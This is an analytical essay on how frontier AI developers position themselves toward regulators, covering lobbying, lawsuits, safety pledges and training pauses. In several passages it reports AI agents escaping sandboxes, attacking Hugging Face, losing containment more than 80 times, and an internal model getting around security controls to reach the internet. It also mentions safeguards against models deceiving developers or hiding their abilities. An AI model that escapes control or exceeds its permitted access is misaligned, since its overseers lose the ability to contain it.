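| Meta | Opposed | No position found | Opposed through trade groups | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No position found | No position found | Supported |
| xAI | Supported by its chief executive, Elon Musk | No position found | No position found | No position found |

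Many of the objections were specific enough for a legislator to answer. OpenAI argued that SB 1047's outside evaluations and incident reports would slow innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage. Meta thought the bill's risk assessments before release were too broad. TechNet said that SB 53's disclosure duties could expose trade secrets or worsen security weaknesses, and the final law lets developers redact what they publish. A developer could also oppose SB 1047 without being hostile to safety. Governor Newsom wrote in his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

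In New York, trade groups with ties to Google and Meta asked Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, warning that it could conflict with federal policy and fragment regulation. She signed it, but by March 2026 an amendment had brought it largely into line with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. A company that was sincerely concerned about differences between state laws now has much less reason to object. If it still opposes both laws, it probably objects to state regulation as such, or to regulation altogether.

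A trade group's position is weaker evidence of any one member's posture than a letter from the company. Resisters in the nursing homes often joined associations, so membership is consistent with resistance. But a group may take positions that some members don't share, and a company can use the group to oppose a bill without signing its own name.

The table probably understates OpenAI's opposition to SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company lobbied against the bill. In a 2025 public letter to Newsom, OpenAI urged California to align with federal and global frameworks and warned that early-stage companies often could not absorb compliance costs that large firms could.

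A year later OpenAI asked California for a stricter law. In a post on 21 August 2026, it said SB 53 should require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards throughout. OpenAI may have resisted regulation at first and later accepted it, as many nursing home managers did. But it also had self-interested reasons. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before, so it needed goodwill in Sacramento. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he thought the safeguards might be needed anyway.

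### Where lobbying stops being argument

Braithwaite's theory treats open argument as healthy because it keeps the two sides in contact. A regulator learns from resisters where a rule is badly drafted, and resisters who win a point are more willing to concede others. For this to work, resisters have to raise objections to the rule that the authority can answer, rather than spend money on defeating the person who wrote it.

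Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) put the total for the group and its affiliates at more than $140 million by April 2026.

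In November 2025, Leading the Future promised to keep Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, out of Congress. According to an article on the site of the advocacy group Encode, Leading the Future described this as payback for his work on the bill and promised to oppose like-minded politicians across the country. It spent $8 million against Bores, who lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that he sees such spending partly as a signal to other politicians that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target.

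If Kovacevich is right, the regulated party is threatening the authority, which is closer to deterrence than to argument. None of the five motivational postures describes this well. Christine Oliver's typology of organisations fits better because it includes attempts to control the source of outside pressure.

In Brockman's defence, people who dislike a law are entitled to campaign against the politicians who wrote it. His donations are also only indirect evidence of how OpenAI will treat the office that receives its incident reports, though they are direct evidence of his own attitude to state legislators.

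Anthropic's political money raises the same concern. Groups that favour regulation, including the Anthropic-funded Public First Action, spent $19 million to support Bores, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First network. The company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be used on elections. Even with that condition, a gift that covers a group's other costs can free money for campaigning. Anthropic's side mostly rewards legislators, which is less menacing than punishing them, but a legislator who owes a seat to a developer's money is also badly placed to regulate that developer.

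Neither side gained much from its spending. Micah Lasher, who won the primary, promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Most of the Republicans the committees backed then lost, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

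Secrecy would be a clearer departure from resistance, which is open by definition. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, says that the super PAC routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. If the allegation is correct, the super PAC was playing games with the Federal Election Commission, but a safety regulator could learn little from that about any developer.

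### Lawsuits and a refusal to sign

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, has sued three states over their AI laws. None of these is a frontier safety law, but the cases show how the company treats state authority.

The California case concerns AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". By July the dispute had reached a federal appeals court. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), from the Knight Institute, a free-speech group, sets out the group's argument there for more transparency.

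In April, xAI sued Colorado over a law against algorithmic discrimination. According to Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law* (2026), the company said the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to make its Grok model reflect the state's views on diversity. The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. Colorado repealed and replaced the law in May, and LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) gives the new version's compliance date as January 2027.

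A Minnesota law bans technology that creates fake intimate images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the court refused to suspend the law, largely because xAI had waited three months after it passed to sue, and that the company has appealed. A company may have legitimate reasons to fight such a ban. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), though critical of Musk, argues that the law had real problems because it was not narrowly tailored.

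xAI's posture toward these states in 2026 is best described as resistance. It objected in public, gave reasons and asked a judge to decide, which means accepting somebody's authority. The strongest rival reading is that its objection is really dismissive. The legal research group LawAI explains that xAI wants to narrow the doctrine that lets governments require businesses to disclose facts, so that it covers only advertising or offers to sell something. This argument would also call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question. A developer that wanted a better-drafted disclosure law would not need to go so far. But lawyers often plead the broadest argument available alongside narrower ones, so the pleading alone doesn't show that xAI rejects disclosure in principle.

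Meta's refusal to sign the European Union's Code of Practice in July 2025 also looks like resistance. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Meta had already lobbied the EU in 2022 and 2023 to limit the Act's safety rules and exempt open-source systems. Its objection was perhaps unsurprising from a company that gave away its models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy.

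Meta broke no rule by refusing to sign a voluntary code. Its refusal could be resistance to that particular code, or it could mean that Meta did not want the European Commission looking closely at its models under any code. The Commission can judge which is more likely from what Meta sends instead. A resister would show in another way that its testing meets the AI Act's requirements, whereas a dismissive company would send as little as possible and wait to see whether anyone objected.

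### Silence and its explanations

The signs of disengagement are mostly things a developer does not do. A disengaged developer publishes no safety framework, releases models without a safety report and leaves questions unanswered. Each of these omissions could also mean that the company lacks staff, has no relevant duty or answers to a different government.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve developers had published safety frameworks by December 2025. None of the twelve was Chinese. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks, and four more had since joined them, so at least eight had not done so.

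xAI was among the twelve, though its framework was less complete than those of its main rivals. METR looked for nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for stopping a release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all nine, while xAI had six. It lacked conditions for halting a model's development, a plan for drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests, and a timetable for testing. The company had also released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and published one about six weeks later.

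xAI as a whole does not seem disengaged, since a company that ignored the authorities would not keep suing them, and xAI also signed the safety chapter of the European Code. Its late report may reflect a young company that hired engineers faster than safety staff, or one that gave the report low priority. A regulator could learn more about the cause by offering xAI help with its testing timetable. A company short of staff should welcome the help, while an indifferent one would probably not reply.

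Chinese developers' engagement with regulation should be judged by their dealings with their own government as well as with foreign ones. The Future of Life Institute found no public position on the American bills or the EU Act from DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. But DeepSeek and Alibaba were plainly engaged with the Chinese government. DeepSeek helped to draft a voluntary Chinese standard on the security of generative AI services, which covers training data, models and safety assessment, and Alibaba helped to draft China's binding standard for labelling AI-generated content. The voluntary standard doesn't mention the catastrophic risks that concern Californian officials, so full compliance with it wouldn't show them how DeepSeek manages those risks.

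Some Chinese models may also have been too small for the Western laws. DeepSeek-V3, the basis of the R1 model that made the company famous in January 2025, used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The usual estimate is six computing operations per parameter per token:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a thirtieth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Later models may exceed one or both, so an official would have to redo the calculation for each release before treating silence as defiance.

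DeepSeek added a safety evaluation to its R1 paper after peer reviewers asked for more detail. *Nature* published the paper in September 2025, eight months after the company released the model. This suggests that DeepSeek could assess safety when somebody whose approval it wanted asked for the results, which makes lack of capacity a weaker explanation but does not count against the other two.

Developers that release open weights have a further excuse, since they cannot monitor copies that other people run. This explains why they might have no record of misuse, but not why they didn't report on tests they could have run before release.

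Silence about incidents is hard to interpret. KQED noted in July 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had not. They may have had no escapes, failed to detect them, or kept quiet because no law required disclosure. Ranking companies by disclosed incidents would make OpenAI and Anthropic look the most dangerous and give the others a reason to stay quiet.

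The evidence therefore doesn't support calling any of these developers disengaged from an authority that clearly has jurisdiction over it. An unanswered letter from such an authority would be much better evidence of disengagement than a missing web page.

### Labels and thresholds

Game players know where a duty begins and arrange to stay just outside it. The simplest method is to label a release as something the duty doesn't cover. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, and a spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model". Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March and published its safety report about three weeks later.

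Both companies had a reasonable explanation. GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, and a full report on every minor release would take time away from testing riskier models. Google published its report before the model's general release, so it seems to have treated the label as a reason for delaying the report rather than omitting it. No statute required either report at the time, so the episodes are evidence of the companies' habits more than of their posture toward a regulator.

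SB 53 gives companies less room for such labels, because it defines a frontier model by computing power. But developers must also report on a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, and somebody has to decide what counts as substantial. A game player would describe large changes as routine updates. An official could check for this by comparing what a company tells the state about a release with how it advertises the release to customers.

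Splitting a company to stay under SB 53's $500 million revenue limit would be harder, because the law counts affiliates' revenue together. The five companies that American plaintiffs usually call frontier developers are all far above the limit. Computing thresholds are more tempting to game, particularly for smaller developers. California counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so developers can't avoid the threshold by moving computation into fine-tuning. It would be reasonable to question a developer that repeatedly stopped just below 10²⁶ operations, although cheaper training methods could produce the same pattern without any intent to avoid the law.

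xAI's decision to sign only the European Code's safety chapter also looks like game playing at first. The company objected publicly that the rest of the Code would harm innovation and that its copyright rules went too far. A game player would more likely sign the chapters that cost least and avoid the one on dangerous models. xAI also objected to disclosing its training data in California, so its partial signature fits the same resistance to rules about data.

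Developers can also move thresholds that they wrote themselves. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that its framework required for more dangerous models, so that the standard no longer had to protect against certain sophisticated insiders. It then applied the revised standard to Opus 4. Many observers would have called this game playing if a less trusted company had done it, and Anthropic's good reputation doesn't make the timing look any better. In its favour, the company published the change and applied the stricter tier as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed it. SB 53 was also not yet law, so there was no regulator to outwit.

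### The alleged breach of SB 53

SB 53 has since made such documents binding, and the first prominent complaint under it concerned a sentence in OpenAI's framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

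OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests, and the company's internal safety advisers agreed. OpenAI was therefore confident it had complied with the law.

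OpenAI's case depends on two of its own judgements. The first is that the framework requires autonomy as well as cybersecurity risk, but Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The second is that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

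This partly resembles the game player's reply in the nursing home example, in which the lawyers find that the standard is lower than it looked. But OpenAI stated its interpretation in a public document when it released the model, so critics could attack it within days. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks, so a skilled game player would have rewritten the sentence before the release and left nobody with grounds for complaint. Careless drafting followed by a convenient interpretation explains the episode at least as well as game playing does.

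California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation, but his office could still have learned something about OpenAI's posture by asking the company to settle the wording of its framework. If OpenAI had made a drafting mistake, it would correct the framework and apply the safeguards to the next model that met the test. A game player would agree to the correction and then argue that the next model fell outside some other term.

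The law's definition of an incident leaves a similar loophole. According to KQED, it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The law therefore did not require a report, and OpenAI did not need to play games to avoid one. It disclosed its role publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face revealed the breach. A developer would be exploiting the rule if it began describing ordinary training runs as evaluations so that the exclusion covered them.

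### OpenAI and California's subpoenas

OpenAI's dispute with California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, fits both resistance and game playing. Bonta's office served the company with a subpoena on 29 September 2026 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave him little beyond blog posts and redacted communications.

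OpenAI's public reply to the lawsuit fits the posture of resistance. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and would keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office. A complaint about being singled out is typical of a resister, who accepts that someone may set rules but thinks that this official is applying them unfairly. OpenAI had also promised a technical report to 15 state attorneys general, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, and had told Bonta that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. Because OpenAI volunteered that number, it is unlikely that the company was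 trying to hide the problem.

The same material could be evidence of game playing, because it could make a thin answer look like a full one. Blog posts and redacted emails count as documents, so a company that hands them over can say it has responded. The number of incidents is also much less useful to an investigator than the records of each one. On this reading, OpenAI gave up little by asking for a stricter SB 53 in August, because it was asking for future rules while withholding what an existing authority wanted.

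Ordinary legal caution could also explain much of this conduct. The records may describe unfixed weaknesses in other companies' systems, and OpenAI's lawyers knew that anything they handed over might become evidence against their client. No court has yet tested Bonta's accusation.

The letters that OpenAI's lawyers sent with the documents would help to show whether the company was resisting or playing games. If the letters listed what the company was holding back, gave reasons and proposed a way for investigators to see it, such as a confidential review, OpenAI was resisting. If they presented the documents as a complete answer, or quietly defined "incident" so that most of the 80 cases fell outside it, OpenAI was playing games. According to the complaint, the company refused to provide the details. An open refusal would suggest resistance, but "refusing" is Bonta's word and may only mean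 that OpenAI did not provide the details.

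## Whether stated safety commitments reveal a developer's posture

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and all five did. Anthropic later endorsed California's SB 53, xAI has sued three states, and OpenAI is in court with California's Attorney General. Companies with such different relationships with the authorities made the same promise, so the promise alone is weak evidence of posture. It may still be some evidence, and a regulator can read a pledge long before it sees how a company responds to a subpoena.

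### The argument from pledges

Anyone who infers commitment from a pledge relies on four premises:

- The pledge states a definite intention about severe risks.
- Companies without that intention seldom publish such a pledge.
- The intention lasts until it is needed.
- A company that intends to control the risks also accepts the authority that oversees them.

Many pledges are not definite enough. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that these commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier. Read literally, they placed no obligations on a company releasing a model slightly weaker than the best one available. xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, describes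 thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", and it is hard to see how the company could break such a promise.

A company's stated position on a risk is also doubtful evidence of its posture toward an authority, since some companies make voluntary promises to limit an authority's involvement. The White House and Seoul pledges are better evidence of that posture than a company's own blog post, because the companies made them to governments.

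The evidence on whether companies' intentions last is mixed. But the argument depends most on the premise that insincere companies don't make safety pledges, and whether that is true depends on how much a company gives up by making one.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking it and the listener can't check it. Cheap talk can still be informative if both sides want the same thing. For example, a developer that is short of testers and wants a regulator's help has no reason to lie about the shortage. But a developer that wants fewer inspections gains from sounding committed to safety whether or not it is.

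A costly signal is an act that shows observers a quality because those without it would find the act too hard to copy. The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, using education as his example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but a degree shows them if less able people find studying so hard that the degree isn't worth it to them. If a degree were equally hard for everyone to get, it would show nothing about ability, however hard it was.

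Suppose that being thought committed is worth G to a developer, perhaps through lighter inspection and easier recruitment. An act separates committed developers from the rest when

cost to the committed ≤ G < cost to the uncommitted.

Suppose G is $50 million. A general pledge costs any developer about $1 million to write and publicise, so committed and uncommitted developers both publish one. Letting an outside auditor read every internal incident log might cost a committed developer $20 million in staff time and security. An uncommitted developer would also have to fix or explain the problems the auditor found, which might bring its cost to $200 million, so only the committed developer opens its logs.

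If the regulator makes the reward for opening the logs too generous, it can no longer tell the committed developer from the uncommitted one. If opening the logs exempted a developer from all later checks, and that exemption was worth $250 million, the uncommitted developer would open its logs too.

Real costs don't divide companies so neatly. Some committed developers can't afford the act, and some uncommitted ones do it anyway for other reasons, so it is better to ask how far a piece of evidence should change a regulator's mind. Suppose that half of all firms are committed, and that 95 per cent of these publish a pledge, as do 80 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a firm with a pledge is committed is

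(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

The pledge has raised the probability that the firm is committed from 50 per cent to 54 per cent. The table adds a costly act that 40 per cent of committed firms and 5 per cent of other firms take. All these percentages are invented.

| What the regulator sees | Share of committed firms | Share of other firms | Probability that the firm is committed |
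|---|---|---|---|
| A pledge | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| No pledge | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| The costly act | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| No costly act | 60% | 95% | 39% |

If a firm could easily have published a safety pledge, the absence of one changes the estimate of its commitment to safety much more than a pledge would. Not taking a step that requires real sacrifice is fairly weak evidence against a firm, since most committed firms don't take it either.

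About twelve independent pledges would move the estimate as far as the single costly act does. But a company's pledges are not independent, because the same executives approve them for much the same reasons. A fifth pledge therefore adds very little evidence to the first four.

The example also puts every developer who is not committed into one group. That group includes both capitulating developers and game players, whom the regulator would want to treat very differently from each other.

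### The White House commitments

Eight more companies signed the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in documents that the companies had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

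| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 43.4% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

These scores average 52.5 per cent, a little below the 53.3 that Wang and colleagues report, so one of them may be a misprint.

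All 16 companies had signed, yet their scores run from 13 to 83 per cent. A signature was evidently a poor guide to how much follow-through a company would later show. Part of the spread arises because the commitments suited some businesses better than others. A company that mostly uses other firms' models has little to report about protecting model weights, while 14 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that generate either.

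The scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A careful company that published nothing would score zero, and the researchers gave credit for a good step even where the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but only 17 fits the company scores.) Some may have had good reason to disclose little, since describing their defences in detail can help a thief.

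The indicator closest to posture is whether a company shares non-public information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. OpenAI also had the highest overall score, so a regulator using the ranking to guess which company would answer a subpoena most fully would have picked OpenAI. California's Attorney General now accuses the company of withholding details of its incidents. A prosecutor's subpoena is more adversarial than a testing agreement, but a regulator could not have foreseen the dispute from the ranking.

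Companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories' existing practices were closer to the commitments. If so, the date of signing is evidence of a company's existing practices, but signing didn't necessarily change them. The study can't settle whether it did, because it has no scores for companies that never signed or for the signatories before they signed.

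### What the Seoul signatories delivered

The Seoul commitments were more specific. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025, and signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

By December 2025, 60 per cent of the eventual signatories had published frameworks, twelve in all. In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve had conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight had conditions for halting its development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, G42 (a company in the United Arab Emirates), Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By this test, which is stricter than publication alone, 30 per cent of the signatories had put into writing what they promised in Seoul.

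The frameworks also covered different subjects. Cohere's deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. These are serious harms, but a framework about them does not really fulfil a promise about catastrophic risk. A regulator who only counted published frameworks would give Cohere the same credit as Google DeepMind, whose framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned models.

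The figures are still somewhat encouraging. No law required most of these companies to publish anything in 2024, and a company that writes down the conditions under which it will stop gives its critics a standard to hold it to. But the figures can't show whether the signatories were more careful than companies that promised nothing.

### Responsible Care and other voluntary programmes

Researchers have made that comparison in the chemical industry. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the main American chemical trade association set up a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes on pollution, accident prevention and dealings with the public. For years, the programme did not require outside checks on compliance, and the association had no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

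Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in a 2000 article, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used the federal government's inventory of toxic releases to compare members' plants with other chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more for their size and sector were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

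This is worse for the argument from pledges than the invented example above, where a pledge was at least weak evidence of commitment. If the dirtiest companies have the most to gain from a better reputation, they may be the keenest to join, and joining is then evidence that a firm is not committed. Suppose 60 per cent of committed firms join a programme and 75 per cent of the others do. Learning that a firm has joined then lowers the probability that it is committed from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent.

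King and Lenox's result does not transfer directly to AI. The trade association required its members to join Responsible Care, so many companies did not choose the programme for its own sake, and the worse polluters may have joined the association for its lobbying. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for this selection by comparing members' plants with statistically similar ones. They found that toxicity-weighted air pollution was about 16 per cent higher at members' plants, a worse result for the programme than King and Lenox's. But they also found that membership reduced accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion hurts the company that owns the plant, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If that is right, developers will be most likely to keep the promises that also protect themselves, such as guarding their model weights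 from thieves.

Timing also mattered in Climate Challenge, a 1990s programme in which American electricity companies promised the government that they would cut greenhouse gas emissions. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho found that participants as a whole did no better than non-participants, but that companies which joined early cut emissions more than those which joined late. This matches the pattern among the White House signatories. A company that pledges early takes a larger risk of being the only one to keep its promise, so an early pledge is a little more informative than a late one.

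### When companies rewrite their promises

A company ought to revise its safety framework as it learns more about a risk. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to stop tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. Revisions have therefore added risks as well as removed them, and two careful companies could reasonably disagree about whether to include persuasion.

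The most consequential revision was version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. It dropped the company's unilateral promise to stop training more dangerous models without adequate safeguards, leaving a narrower promise that depends partly on whether Anthropic is in the lead. Anthropic also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as not being firm commitments.

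Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if rivals carried on. The company also argued that the science of testing had proved too uncertain to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not meet the strictest security requirements alone. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

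Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting that it won't keep a promise, since a cynical company could have left the old wording in place and found a reason why it never applied. But the timing invites suspicion, because SB 53 had come into force less than two months earlier. As METR quotes it, the law requires a large developer to "comply with" its own framework. Breaking a promise that would previously have harmed only a developer's reputation could now lead to a fine. No public evidence shows that this influenced Anthropic, and the company's stated reasons would have applied without the law.

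The revision also shows how quickly an assessment can go out of date. In its December 2025 comparison, METR credited Anthropic with conditions for halting development, based on version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced two months later.

After Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, it paused or delayed training twice within nine months. A regulator who had followed only the wording of the promise would have expected the company to become less cautious, so the pauses are better evidence of its posture.

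### Anthropic's six-week delay

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, one of them during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It delayed training again in September, when an internal model got around its security controls and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). A pause after an incident reveals little about a developer's posture, because the company has something to repair, officials and reporters are watching, and even an executive with no interest in safety could see a reason to wait.

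The second came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, and that no incident or suspected incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Amodei also said he would extend the delay if necessary.

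The delay counts as a costly signal only if it hurt Anthropic and would have been less attractive to an uncommitted company. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus, which warns that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A prospectus is a better source than an essay because investors can sue over false statements in it.

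Any estimate of what the delay cost Anthropic is guesswork. The company had revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months, according to EconoTimes, or about $5.1 billion every six weeks. The delay did not interrupt sales of existing models. If releasing the next one late lost the company a tenth of six weeks' revenue, the cost would be roughly $500 million. That is a large sum for a symbolic act, but small next to the $81 billion the company had just raised (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The cost could also be far higher if a rival used the time to gain a permanent lead.

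An uncommitted company would have lost the same sales by delaying, so the difference must lie in what each kind of company gains from the delay. Better alignment is worth more to a developer that cares about the risk. Protection against theft is very valuable to any developer, since stolen weights would give a competitor the product for nothing. The prospectus, as EconoTimes reports it, mentions only theft, while Amodei's essay gives both reasons. The more of the six-week delay the company spent on preventing theft, the less the delay reveals about its attitude to safety.

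Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that Anthropic's six-week delay did much to slow the technology. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in their model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the announced six weeks, though they think this estimate is slightly too low. The modelled effect is small mainly because Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research.

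This estimate is about how much the delay helped the public, whereas its value as a signal depends on how much Anthropic gave up. A company could in principle sacrifice a lot for something that helps nobody, and the sacrifice would still be informative. But the two are connected here, because if research went on more or less as usual, Anthropic also gave up less than six weeks of its lead. Amodei may be right that six weeks matters commercially, and Lifland may be right that it hardly matters for safety, but the estimate is still a reason to think the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds.

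Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making later models more capable. In the same forecasting model, this wait has a larger effect than the six weeks because it recurs with every new model. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by four weeks, if the company kept to the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and the new measures to slowing from 90 km/h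 to 85. The wait is weaker evidence of posture because Anthropic calls it an experiment and can end it at any time.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computing power to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would blow the whistle on such a public deception. That is plausible if the company lied outright, but less so if it gave a flattering description of a normal schedule, which employees might not even consider dishonest. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee. These evaluators could settle the question by publishing the original training schedule, or at least confirming that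 one existed.

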